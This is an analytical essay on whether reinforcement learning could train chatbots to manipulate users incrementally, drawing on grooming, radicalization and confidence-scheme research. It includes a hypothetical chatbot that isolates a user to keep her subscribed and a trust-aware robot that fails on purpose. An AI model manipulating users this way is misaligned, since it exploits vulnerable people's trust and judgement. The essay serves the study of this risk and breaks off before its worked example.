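# Incremental manipulation of users by dialogue agents trained with reinforcement learning

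## What incremental manipulation is and how dialogue agents are trained

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's ability to reason. It is incremental when it stretches over many messages or conversations and the earlier steps help the later ones succeed. People who groom children, recruit for extremist groups or run confidence schemes often work this way. A dialogue agent is a program, today usually a large language model, that converses with a person. Developers commonly shape its replies with reinforcement learning, which trains the agent by trial and error using a numerical reward. It is an open question whether this method could produce an agent that manipulates people incrementally without anyone intending it.

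In an invented example, Nora uses a chatbot that keeps notes between conversations. On Monday she writes that her sister forgot her birthday. The chatbot replies that this must have hurt and asks whether it has happened before, which it has, twice. On Thursday Nora writes that she might ring her sister, and the chatbot replies that she owes nobody the first call and can wait until she feels ready. A week later she mentions that her friend Tom thinks she is overreacting. The chatbot asks whether it gets tiring to explain herself to people who were not there. In the fourth week Nora writes that she may cancel her subscription. She keeps it after the chatbot answers that the choice is entirely hers, and adds that these talks seem to be the one place where she has not had to defend herself.

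A tactful friend could have sent any one of those messages, but they look worse when read in order. The replies draw out a grievance, put off the phone call that might have ended it, and recast a friend who disagrees as someone who does not understand. The last message then plays on an isolation that the earlier ones helped to produce, and it would have made no sense on the first Monday. We can call the question about Tom a preparatory turn, meaning a message that achieves little by itself but makes a later one more successful.

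The same transcript could also come from a harmless agent. The chatbot may reply warmly to whatever anyone writes, and Nora may have been drifting away from her sister anyway. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a similar scenario, in which an assistant keeps validating one person's account of a quarrel across sessions, but offers it as an illustration, not as evidence that this happens. The paper also gives reasons why such a pattern is hard to identify. Someone can save and inspect a dangerous answer, but a slow loss of confidence leaves no comparable record. A person who grows isolated while using an assistant may be using it because of the isolation. Measuring the change also requires first choosing an outcome, a duration and a baseline. Advice is supposed to change people, so a change alone doesn't prove manipulation. Judging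 Nora's case requires a definition of manipulation and some knowledge of what the chatbot's training favoured.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

Manipulation is usually contrasted with rational persuasion, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as influence by honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the person's own scrutiny. If the chatbot had set out what the subscription costs and what Nora gets for it, and she had agreed, that would count as rational persuasion. The word "persuasion" on its own is ambiguous, though, because Akbulut and colleagues use it for any influence on belief or behaviour, with manipulation as a harmful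 subset.

Deception means causing false beliefs. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a special case of manipulation, since manipulation doesn't require falsehood. For example, I could try to keep you off a plane by telling you about real recent crashes. Nora's chatbot likewise told her nothing false.

Coercion leaves the victim's reasoning intact but removes every acceptable option except one, so the victim rationally takes the one that remains. A chatbot that threatened to publish Nora's messages would be coercing her. Nudging changes how options are presented without removing any, as when a cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level or a form comes with the renewal box already ticked. Philosophers disagree about whether nudges are manipulative and which psychological mechanisms would make them so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's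 *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate because patients then tend to accept the operation.

Manipulation itself has no agreed definition either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts most theories into three families, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, tricking people into a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or putting them under pressure that falls short of coercion. Each family has trouble with cases that seem clear. Literal bypassing fits subliminal advertising as people imagine it, but excludes guilt trips, which their targets notice and think about. A looser definition of bypassing that covers every non-rational influence would also count graphic smoking warnings and dressing well for an interview as manipulation. Trickery accounts for Iago but not for a teenager who nags for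 a phone, while the reverse is true of pressure. Some philosophers, including Shlomo Cohen, have given up on necessary and sufficient conditions and treat manipulation as a cluster of features that come in degrees.

This is why the definition above says "bypassing or weakening". Without "weakening", it would exclude the guilt trip. But the word also makes manipulation a matter of degree, so small steps are hard to classify, because no single message weakens Nora's judgement by an amount anyone would object to. It makes more sense to ask whether, after four weeks, she had become less able to weigh her sister's side, Tom's opinion and the price of the subscription.

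### Four questions to ask of a system

Carroll and colleagues propose looking at incentive, intent, covertness and harm when an AI system is suspected of manipulation, but they do not settle on a definition.

A system has an incentive to behave in some way if doing so would raise its reward in training. A causal influence diagram can show this with arrows that run from causes to effects. The system has an incentive to control some feature of a person if a path leads from its actions, through that feature, to its reward. In Nora's case, if the reward counts renewals, the path would run from the replies to her distance from her sister and Tom, then to the renewed subscription and the reward. If the reward is a stranger's rating of one reply, no path runs through her isolation. Carroll and colleagues stress that an incentive does not guarantee the behaviour, since training may be too short,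 the data too limited or the model too weak. The behaviour can also arise without an incentive, because a language model can learn manipulative talk by imitating novels and web pages, which are full of it.

The paper defines intent without making a claim about a system's inner life. A system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents. The paper discusses testing for intent by changing what the system's actions bring about and seeing whether the behaviour adapts. Suppose users like Nora renewed only while they were on good terms with their families. If further training under that arrangement produced a chatbot that urged her to make the call, the original replies would look much less like generic warmth.

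Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if the person assents to it and coercion if not. The nagging teenager is a problem for this view, since everyone in the house knows what the teenager wants. The dispute matters less for incremental manipulation, because Nora can read every message and still not notice the direction in which they are pushing her.

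Whether the chatbot harmed Nora depends on whether she would have been better off had it acted otherwise. Comparing her with herself a month earlier would count every change as damage, including anything she learned. Comparing her with how she would be if she had never opened the app is fairer, but nobody has observed that outcome. Akbulut and colleagues make the problem easier by distinguishing two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong of bypassing a person's judgement, and it occurs even if things turn out well. Outcome harm occurs only if beliefs or behaviour change against the person's interests. Two measurements used throughout the research correspond to these harms. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy is how far people change as a result. The Google DeepMind team measured both in a study with human participants.

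A trained system can manipulate people without a plan or even an aim, though a human manipulator normally has one. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), an early paper on how language systems might misbehave without anyone misusing them, therefore defines manipulation without requiring either. Under its definition, an agent's communication is manipulative if the human responds in a way that benefits the agent because the message bypassed their deliberation, induced a faulty mental state or put them under pressure. "Benefit" here means something measurable, such as higher reward. A misleading remark is therefore an error if it gains the agent nothing but manipulation if it reliably gains reward, whether or not anything in the system resembles a wish to mislead.

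Carroll and colleagues raise two objections. First, the objective alone is not enough to identify everything a system had reason to learn, because the system also learns from its training data. Second, a definition that does not require intent could count a single random trial as manipulation. Both objections seem right, but they concern which behaviours count as manipulation. They do not rule out that a behaviour can serve an end that nobody, including the system, ever represented. Explaining how that happens requires looking at the training.

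### How reinforcement learning shapes a dialogue agent

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, starts with the example of a thermostat. The thermostat measures the room's temperature and can switch a heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The rule that picks an action for each temperature is its policy. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, training makes the actions that tended to precede reward more likely, and the thermostat ends up heating a cold room without needing a concept of comfort.

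In a dialogue agent, the policy chooses the next reply from the conversation so far. It starts as a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, rather than as a random policy, so it can already produce sympathy, flattery and guilt trips. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. No step in this loop checks why a response scored well. If renewals count towards the reward, and replies that leave people like Nora slightly more alone tend to precede renewals, the update makes those replies more frequent, for the same reason that the thermostat learns to switch on the heater.

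Where the rating comes from matters a great deal. No sensor detects a good reply, so developers usually pay people to compare pairs of replies and then train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. A standard formula links its scores to those choices:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,y) - r(c,y')\big)$$

Here $c$ is the conversation so far, $y$ and $y'$ are two candidate replies, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two replies score equally, the predicted chance that a rater prefers $y$ is 50%; if $y$ scores two points higher, it is about 88%. Developers then train the policy to increase these predicted scores. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model is a proxy for what people want and optimizing hard against it exploits its flaws.

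Paid raters judge replies to other people's problems. They can still be misled, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that confident wording may win their approval for wrong answers. But raters have not talked to the agent for weeks, as a user may have, and the user gives feedback after the agent has had the chance to influence them. That feedback may be a thumbs-up, which OpenAI has used as one reward signal among several, or it may be behaviour, such as staying in the conversation or coming back the next day. *Alignment of Language Agents* uses the term feedback tampering for an agent that manipulates a person into giving it better feedback, and suggests that one possible remedy is to have one person talk to the agent and another judge it. When an agent is trained on users' own reactions, the same person does both.

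The other big choice is how much of the conversation the reward covers. In the standard set-up, Lambert explains, prompts come from a fixed collection and the model's reply does not determine what the person writes next, so each episode is one prompt and one reply. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) formalizes this as a decision problem with a horizon of 1, meaning that only one turn counts when a reply is scored. Including longer conversations in the training data does not necessarily change this. According to *MUSIC* (2025), a paper on reward models for conversations, widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs, or of conversations that differ only in the final turn. In this set-up, the model can be rewarded for the question about Tom because it sounds kind, but not because Nora later renews her subscription.

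That makes it much harder for a chatbot to learn preparatory turns, but it doesn't hinder every kind of gradual harm. A chatbot that says something pleasing at each turn may lead a user a long way from where they started, even if no turn was rewarded for what it set up.

Developers have reasons to lengthen the horizon, since much of what makes a tutor or a counsellor good shows up late. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn methods, describes a recent shift towards optimizing whole conversations. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) lengthened the horizon for a live product, Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot Ash. They trained a model to predict 39 signals of how real users would behave after a given reply. Some signals concern the next few messages, such as whether the user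 gains an insight, agrees or complains. Others concern whether the user returns within some number of days. The researchers scored candidate replies by a weighted sum of these predictions and trained the chatbot to prefer replies with high scores.

Rewarding an agent when users return can serve those users. Zhu and colleagues point out that people who stop coming back cannot benefit, and they combine return with signals meant to track users' welfare. But this kind of reward also means that a reply today can change a person in a way that affects what they do next week, and therefore the agent's reward, which was not possible in single-turn training. Whether an agent learns to exploit this depends partly on the discount factor, which sets how much later turns count, and on credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier turns led to a reward.

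### Three claims in one question

The claim that reinforcement learning could turn a dialogue agent into an incremental manipulator depends on three others: that the reward favours incremental manipulation over honest alternatives, that training leads the agent to this behaviour, and that the behaviour works on people. Each requires different evidence. Researchers can often establish what a reward favours by analysing the set-up, without training anything. They need trained agents to find out which behaviours training produces, and evidence from people to find out whether those behaviours work on them. If a model manipulates when instructed to, that is some evidence of its ability but very little evidence of what an ordinary reward would teach it.

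One of these claims can also be true when another is false. A reward may favour a four-week strategy that training never finds, because every step has to appear by chance before an update can strengthen it. An agent that practises on a simulated user (a language model playing the person) may learn a tactic that exploits the simulation but has no effect on Nora. *Alignment of Language Agents* warned early on that simulated humans have quirks that real ones lack. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system with little power to change people has little incentive to try. When an agent trains on real users, gradual influence earns nothing unless it already works on some of them, so the claim about the reward depends partly on the claim about people.

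## How grooming, radicalization and confidence schemes proceed in stages

Much of the evidence that gradual influence works on people comes from crimes. Researchers have described child grooming, terrorist recruitment and confidence fraud with stage models, which divide a scheme into steps with different functions. They separate the steps that get offenders what they want from the steps that only make this possible. But the evidence for these models is weaker than their numbered stages suggest. The popular explanation for why the schemes work, that a person who agrees to something small will then agree to something big, is also less well supported than it may seem.

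### Child grooming

In grooming, an adult manipulates a child, and often the adults around the child, to make sexual abuse easier to commit and harder to discover. *Stability of Cybergrooming Victimization Among Adolescents* (2026) distinguishes online grooming from sexual solicitation by the relationship a groomer builds, since solicitation is more often a single, one-sided approach.

*Validation of the Sexual Grooming Model of Child Sexual Abusers* (Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor, 2020) describes five stages of in-person grooming. In victim selection, the offender looks for a child with unmet emotional needs or little supervision. The offender then gains access to the child and isolates them, which provides time without witnesses and weakens the child's ties to family and friends. In trust development, the offender wins the cooperation of the child and often of nearby adults. In desensitization,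 the offender shifts the child's boundaries in steps, each only slightly different from what the child already accepts. In maintenance, which follows the abuse, the offender keeps the child silent so that the abuse can continue.

Desensitization is the only stage that clearly consists of small steps. The other stages change how the child judges those steps. Isolation, for example, leaves the child without another adult to ask whether something is normal. *Understanding cyber grooming in children and adolescents* (2026), a review of the research, adds that children may mistake an offender's attention for affection, which makes it harder for them to recognize manipulative intent. Offenders also direct much of their effort at people other than the child. Winters and colleagues describe how offenders win over caregivers and gain respected positions in a community, both to reach the child and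 to make disclosure less likely.

The researchers tested the model's content validity, meaning whether its parts belong to grooming. They collected 77 possible grooming behaviours from 51 books and articles, then sent a survey to the people who had published this literature. Of the 44 they could reach, 18 completed it. These experts rated the relevance of every stage and behaviour on a four-point scale, and the researchers kept those that at least 14 of the 18 rated as relevant or very relevant. All five stages passed, with 16 or 17 votes each, but only 42 of the 77 behaviours did. For 39 of those 42, most experts chose the stage the researchers had assigned in advance.

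The specialists therefore agree on a vocabulary, but the study did not compare the model with actual cases, so it does not show whether offenders follow it. The experts had also written some of the literature from which the behaviours came, and Winters and colleagues acknowledge that they may have endorsed items because they knew them from theory. Winters and colleagues reply that the panel would then have approved most of the list, whereas it rejected almost half. This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that the panel approved everything, but its eighteen members could still share a mistaken picture of how offenders behave.

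The survey also does not establish an order for the stages. Winters and colleagues do not know whether every offender goes through all five stages or whether the stages occur in sequence. A parent who abuses a child, for example, already has access. An offender who meets resistance may go back to building trust, and can build trust and desensitize the child at the same time. *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone* (2025) similarly qualifies O'Connell's model of online grooming, in which offenders also assess how closely adults are watching before they make the relationship exclusive. The stages seem more like tasks, some of which may be unnecessary in an offender's circumstances.

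### Radicalization

The psychologist Fathali Moghaddam proposed in 2005 that people reach terrorism as if they were climbing a narrowing staircase. On the ground floor, they perceive injustice and feel deprived compared with others. On the first floor they look for ways to improve their situation, on the second they become angry at the supposed culprits, and on the third they come to see terrorism as justified. On the fourth floor they join a terrorist group. On the fifth they learn to regard enemy civilians as less than human, which makes killing them seem acceptable. Fewer people reach each floor than the one below, and nobody can skip a floor.

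McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, object that the staircase makes moving from approval of violence to membership in a violent group look like just one more step. In the polls they cite, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. That is about 50,000 adults in each country, of whom perhaps hundreds have acted. McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them.

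Some people also join a militant group without first accepting its ideology. They may want to follow a friend or relative, take personal revenge, gain status or escape their problems. The terrorism researcher Marc Sageman studied 172 participants in anti-Western jihad and found that ties of family and friendship were the key to how they became involved. Some of the people he describes adopted the ideology only after joining.

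McCauley and Moskalenko therefore replace the staircase with two pyramids. The pyramid of opinion runs from people who don't care about a cause, through sympathizers and those who justify violence, to those who feel a personal duty to commit it. The pyramid of action runs from people who do nothing, through legal activists and those who break the law, to those who attack civilians. A person can skip levels in either pyramid, move up or down, and be high in one and low in the other. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) keeps this distinction and cites survey research in which willingness to take legal action and willingness to take illegal action were separate dimensions.

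The psychologist John Horgan describes radicalization as a usually gradual progression from legal protest, to carrying messages or scouting a location, to shooting and bombing. McCauley and Moskalenko call this the slippery slope and list it as one mechanism among several. Other mechanisms resemble a groomer's tasks. Losing a partner, a job or a home can leave a person open to new people and ideas, and a group's norms have more power over members who have nobody else to turn to.

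A groomer deliberately isolates a person, but a bereavement or a police crackdown can do the same without a manipulator. McCauley and Moskalenko discuss the sociologist Donatella della Porta, who compared underground groups in Italy, Germany and the Basque Country with al-Qaeda. She traced their violence to escalation between police and militants and to rivalry among activist groups. Each side reacts to the other's last move. A person caught up in this may change a great deal in small steps without anyone planning the outcome.

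### Confidence schemes

Fraud usually has a planner. David Maurer, a linguist who learned the slang of professional swindlers by talking to them, described their most elaborate schemes in *The Big Con* (1940). The swindlers pick a wealthy stranger and win his confidence. They introduce him to a partner who seems to have a dishonest but certain way of making money, for example on horse races, and they let him make a real profit from it. Then they work out how much he could raise, send him home to fetch it, and take it from him in a fake betting shop or brokerage where accomplices play the staff and customers. Finally, they get him out of the way quietly and arrange for the police not to act.

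The early profit, which swindlers called the convincer, is a good human example of a preparatory turn. It costs the gang money and brings in nothing unless the victim returns with more. Making the offer dishonest also protects the gang later, because a victim who thinks he was helping to cheat somebody will hesitate to go to the police.

In *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952), the sociologist Erving Goffman described what happens after the victim of a confidence scheme has lost his money. An angry victim is a danger to the gang, so one of the swindlers may stay behind to console him and help him accept the loss. Goffman argued that the victim has also lost his image of himself as a shrewd man, and that the consoler offers him a way of seeing the affair that he can live with. Most of the essay is about ordinary institutions that do something similar, such as employers who soften a demotion or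 shops that let a customer complain to somebody sympathetic. Consoling someone is normally kind, and the swindler's consolation is part of a fraud only because of the swindle that came before it.

Monica Whitty, a psychologist who studies online fraud, built a stage model of romance scams largely from interviews with victims and published it in 2013 as the Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model. In the model, a victim who wants to find an ideal partner comes across a profile that appears to offer one. The scammer builds intimacy and trust through a period of grooming, then starts asking for money. The first request may be small, to test how the victim responds. If the victim pays, the scammer presents new crises and asks for more. Some scammers also sexually exploit the victim online, and some return in another role to take more money after the victim has discovered the fraud.

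"Pig butchering" combines Maurer's convincer with Whitty's courtship. Criminals named the scheme after the practice of fattening an animal before slaughter, and Interpol has asked people to say "romance baiting" instead, out of respect for the victims. The scammer forms a friendship or romance online and, often only after weeks, mentions a profitable investment. The victim deposits a modest sum on a fake trading platform, watches it appear to grow and may be able to withdraw some of it. The victim then deposits larger sums, but when they try to withdraw the full balance, the platform demands taxes or fees. *Persuasive Schemes for Financial Exploitation in Online Romance Scam* (Fangzhou Wang and Xiaoli Zhou, 2023) describes this progression from courtship to investment in China, where the scheme first spread.

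*How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?* (2024), by John Griffin and Kevin Mei, traces payments connected to cryptocurrency addresses that scam victims had reported. It identifies more than 100,000 small transfers out of the criminals' network that look like inducements to victims. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory of how a friendship developed, although a payment record cannot prove what a payment was for. Trafficked workers run many of the scam conversations under threat, often from scripts, so the person typing a message may not know why it comes at that point in the sequence.

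### How far to trust the models

All these models are based on schemes that succeeded. Researchers interview victims who paid, or examine the lives of people who committed attacks, and look for what the cases have in common. This method cannot show how often the same steps fail. Someone who exchanged affectionate messages with a scammer for a month and then lost interest has no loss to report and probably never appears in a study.

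McCauley and Moskalenko point to a study by Bartlett, Birdwell and King, who compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 Muslims who held radical views but were not violent. Both groups had experienced some exclusion from society, distrusted the government and hated its foreign policy, and many people in both had gone through an identity crisis. Without the comparison group, researchers could have mistaken each of these for a stage on the way to violence. The terrorists differed in that they loathed Western culture, had a shallower understanding of Islam, and were less likely to have joined political protests, studied at university or held a job.

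The steps of a scheme often look like the steps of an ordinary relationship. Athletes have to trust their coaches, and a coach may have good reasons to phone or praise them. *Sexual Violence and the Coach–Athlete Relationship*, a review of research on abuse in sport, reports that such friendly behaviour also keeps athletes from recognizing that a coach is overstepping boundaries. Winters and colleagues also say it remains unclear how to tell the behaviours in their model from innocent contact.

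Suppose, for illustration, that one in 200 adults who work with children is grooming a child, and that 90% of groomers and 20% of the other adults give a child special attention. Among 10,000 such adults, 45 groomers and 1,990 others would do this, so only about 2% of the adults who give a child special attention would be groomers.

Combinations of signs are more informative. If three independent signs with these same frequencies occurred together, the figure would rise from 2% to about 31%. Winters and colleagues similarly recommend more vigilance when several behaviours appear together, often or in severe forms. But the signs are unlikely to be independent, because a warm and generous adult will tend to show several of them. The real improvement would therefore be smaller.

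Grooming seems easier to recognise in hindsight than it is at the time. In an earlier study, Winters and Jeglic found that people who learn that someone has committed a sexual offence overestimate how likely they would have been to predict it from the person's behaviour. In another, they found that the general public has trouble identifying grooming when it has not been told the outcome. Survivors can face the same problem with their own past. *Obstacles in the Process of Dealing With Child Sexual Abuse*, which analyses reports to Germany's national inquiry, counts behaviour as grooming only where survivors themselves came to describe it as manipulative, and one survivor explains only in retrospect how the offender seems to have chosen his victims. Such recognition may well be correct, but it doesn't show how visible the pattern was at the time. Nora's conversations with her chatbot also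 looked more sinister once we knew that she would think about cancelling her subscription.

The stage models still have some use. Offenders' and victims' accounts and payment records all show early acts that served later ones, and it is hard to see why else a swindler would hand over real money. But the models don't establish how much an early step contributes. To measure that, researchers have to give the early step to a random subset of similar people and compare how many in each group go along with the later one.

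### Does a small request lead to a large one?

In the foot-in-the-door technique, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, someone makes a small request before the large one they care about. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the classic experiments in 1966. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, an essay for psychology teachers, examines their paper in detail.

In one experiment, a caller from a supposed consumer group rang women in Palo Alto, California, and asked them to answer questions about household soaps. Three days later, the caller asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house counting and classifying the products there. There were three comparison groups. The caller only described the survey to one group, and asked another to agree to it but never asked the questions. The third, a control group, received no call before the large request.

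In the better-known experiment, an experimenter asked residents to display a three-inch sign or sign a petition, either about safe driving or about keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, a different person asked them to put up a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in front of their house for at least a week.

| Large request | First contact | Share who agreed to the large request |
|---|---|---|
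| Home visit | None | 22% |
| Home visit | Heard a description of the survey | 27.8% |
| Home visit | Asked to take part, but got no questions | 33.3% |
| Home visit | Asked to take part, and answered if willing | 52.8% |
| Large sign | None | Under 20% |
| Large sign | Small request with a different topic or task | 47% |
| Large sign | Small safe-driving sign | 76% |

As Macmillan Learning points out, these percentages include people who refused the small request. In the sign experiment, Freedman and Fraser did not report how many had accepted it. Counting the refusers was the right choice, because people who will answer a stranger's questions about soap are probably more obliging to begin with. If Freedman and Fraser had dropped the refusers, they would have compared obliging people with everybody, and an effect would have appeared even if the first request had changed no one.

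Later experiments mostly found a much smaller effect. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984) pooled the existing studies in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* and found that, even under the best conditions, the correlation between receiving the small request and agreeing to the large one was 0.17. If half of all participants agree to the large request, this means that 58.5% of those who received the small request first agree, compared with 41.5% of those who did not. The gap between 20% and 76% in the sign experiment corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

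Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, report that nobody has since obtained an effect as large as the original one. They repeated the home-visit experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Willingness to comply had also fallen over the decade. Macmillan Learning questions whether any woman today would let a group of unknown men search her home because of a phone call. If almost nobody would, an earlier request can make little difference. I therefore take the result as a warning against assuming that a technique will work in a different time and place, rather than as proof that it never works.

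Dillard and colleagues found that the technique also requires a request that serves a good cause, and that its success depends on whether the first request comes with an incentive. The length of the delay made no difference in their pooled data, but who asks does seem to matter. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) had either the same person or a new one make the large request, either immediately or two days later. Compliance fell below that of a control group when the same person asked again immediately, and rose above it in the other three conditions.

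This makes it hard to explain a whole scheme by the foot-in-the-door effect. The same scammer or groomer normally makes every request, so requests that follow too quickly could put the victim off. Spreading them over days or weeks may avoid this, which would be one reason these schemes proceed slowly. The need for a good cause fits a romance scam, where the victim believes they are helping someone in trouble, much better than an investment fraud, where the victim expects to make money.

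A small first act can even reduce what a person does later. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* contrasts the foot-in-the-door effect with slacktivism, in which people who make a small gesture for a cause feel less need to do more. Research on blood donation has found that such gestures lead to more support in some cases but not others.

### Why a first step might matter

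The oldest explanation is self-perception. People partly learn what they are like by watching what they do, so a woman who answers questions about soap may conclude that she is the kind of person who helps with surveys. If so, a more demanding first act should have a larger effect, because it is stronger evidence about oneself. Dillard and colleagues did not find this and judged the theory seriously flawed. Dolinski (2009) raised a simpler objection, citing two small studies which showed that people normally face several requests every day and refuse some. One phone call about soap seems unlikely to settle how a woman sees herself when she has probably said both yes and no to other people before the second call.

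Other evidence, however, suggests that self-image plays some role. Burger and Guadagno (2003), in *Self-Concept Clarity and the Foot-In-The-Door Procedure*, asked students to sign a letter supporting aid for the homeless and later invited them to help with a food drive. Signing the letter made students more likely to help if they had a clear idea of who they were. But it would have been just as natural to predict that people who are unsure of themselves learn the most about themselves from one small act.

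Another explanation is that people want to be consistent. After freely agreeing to one request, they would feel uncomfortable refusing a similar one, or they would not want to look fickle. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* adds two conditions from this line of research: the person must feel free to refuse and must have no outside reason for agreeing, such as a payment, which would explain why incentives matter.

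The broader theory behind this is cognitive dissonance, which holds that people who act against their beliefs feel a tension and often resolve it by changing the beliefs. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested a standard version of it with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Participants wrote an essay against their own view, with or without a sense of free choice. Dissonance theory predicts that attitudes will change more in people who felt free, but the researchers found no significant difference. Those who argued against their own view did shift more than those who wrote a neutral essay, so the writing may have changed attitudes for a different reason.

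In *When replication fails*, a reply to critics of the study, Sleegers (2024) agrees that the result does not refute dissonance theory. It applies even less directly to the foot-in-the-door technique, where nobody has to act against their beliefs. But free choice is supposed to be what turns agreement to a small request into a commitment, and it made no detectable difference in the largest test of a closely related situation.

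A third explanation is sunk cost, which doesn't involve self-image. People tend to continue with something because they have already put money, time or effort into it, even when they can't get it back. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer showed this in 1985 by giving randomly chosen buyers of theatre season tickets an unexpected discount. Buyers who had paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season. Sunk cost can hardly explain the home visits, since people who had answered a few questions about soap had put in little effort, and a search of their cupboards wouldn't make it worthwhile. It fits fraud much better. A victim who has deposited $40,000 and is told to pay a $5,000 "tax" to withdraw it has an obvious motive to pay, and refusing also means admitting that the $40,000 is lost.

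A small request can also show who is likely to agree to a larger one, even if it persuades nobody. In Freedman and Fraser's home-visit experiment, only about two-thirds of the women asked to answer questions about soap agreed, and none of those who refused later accepted the visit. If the questions had persuaded nobody, and the women who refused them would have refused the visit anyway, a caller who approached only the rest would still have raised the success rate from 22% to about 33%. The computer scientist Cormac Herley made a similar argument about email fraud in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are From Nigeria?* (2012). An implausible first message drives away sceptical readers, so the scammer doesn't spend weeks on people who would never pay.

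A scheme that starts with small requests may sort people, by finding those already willing to hand over large sums, or persuade them to become willing. In both cases, the people who hand over large sums have agreed to smaller ones before, so this pattern doesn't show whether they were sorted or persuaded. Real schemes probably do both. The experiments support a modest persuasive effect from a single small request, but we can't infer from them what happens after twenty. The effects could add up, wear off or turn into suspicion.

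This also means the foot-in-the-door effect is at most one part of the explanation. The offenders described above isolate people, gain their affection, pay them early profits and give them something to lose, none of which the caller in Palo Alto did.

### Functions that the schemes share

The stages of grooming, radicalization and confidence schemes are more alike in function than in order, so one could look for those functions elsewhere, including in a chatbot's conversations. Radicalization fits this pattern least well, because often no single person directs it and circumstances can drive part of the process.

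- Selecting means finding a person on whom the later steps are likely to succeed. Groomers look for unmet needs, Maurer's swindlers for money, and romance scammers for people who are already hoping to meet someone. A scheme can also select as it goes along, by dropping those who resist.
- Gaining access means getting time with the person, preferably away from anyone who might object. In radicalization, friends and relatives often provide the access, and the group becomes more powerful as outside ties weaken.
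- Building trust means giving the person reasons to rely on the offender or the group, for example through affection, a good reputation or an early profit. The trust may extend to bystanders who would otherwise intervene.
- Securing small commitments means getting the person to accept limited steps that shift a boundary, reveal how willing they are or leave them with something to lose. Desensitization, minor errands for a militant group and a modest first deposit all do this.
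- Extracting means obtaining what the scheme is for, such as sexual abuse, participation in violence or money. The grooming model has no separate stage for it, because the abuse falls between desensitization and maintenance.
- Maintaining means keeping the person silent, reconciled or available for more. It includes a groomer's demand for secrecy, the consolation that Goffman described and the scammer who comes back in a new role.

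## When a reward makes gradual influence worth learning

A swindler may let a victim win money on a horse race in order to take more later. A dialogue agent could similarly learn to give up some reward now for more later if its training counts later rewards and its early messages change how a person responds to later ones. Before training an agent, we can work out when this strategy would increase its total reward.

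### A conversation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each turn $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$ and the agent takes an action $a_t$, which earns a reward and affects the next state. In a conversation the action is a reply. The state includes what both sides have written, but also the user's trust and beliefs, which the agent can only infer from the user's messages. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total of discounted rewards:

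$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

If the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward ten turns away counts for about 35% of its value. If γ is 0, only the reward for the current reply counts.

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) applies this objective to a robot that clears a table while a person watches and can step in. The robot earns 1 point for moving a plastic bottle and 3 for a wine glass, but nothing if the person takes over. A robot that considers only the next reward reaches for the glass, and a nervous person stops it. When the state included the person's trust, the robot moved the bottles first and the glass once it estimated that trust was high enough. In experiments with 201 people online and 20 beside a real robot, participants intervened significantly less often.

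Nobody had programmed the robot to build trust. The bottles served as preparatory turns, which were harmless because the robot could carry the glass. When the researchers modelled a robot that was likely to drop the glass, it sometimes deliberately failed with a bottle so that an overly trusting person would step in. The same mathematics can also lead to worse behaviour. *ToP-ToM* (2023), another paper on trust-aware robots, describes earlier work in which people who distrusted a robot ignored its advice or did the opposite. Planning for reward then led the robot to manipulate them.

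A two-turn conversation is enough to show when a reward makes gradual influence worth learning. Suppose a chatbot can help a user, bond with them by taking their side, or exploit them, for example by talking them out of cancelling a subscription they don't need. The rewards below are invented.

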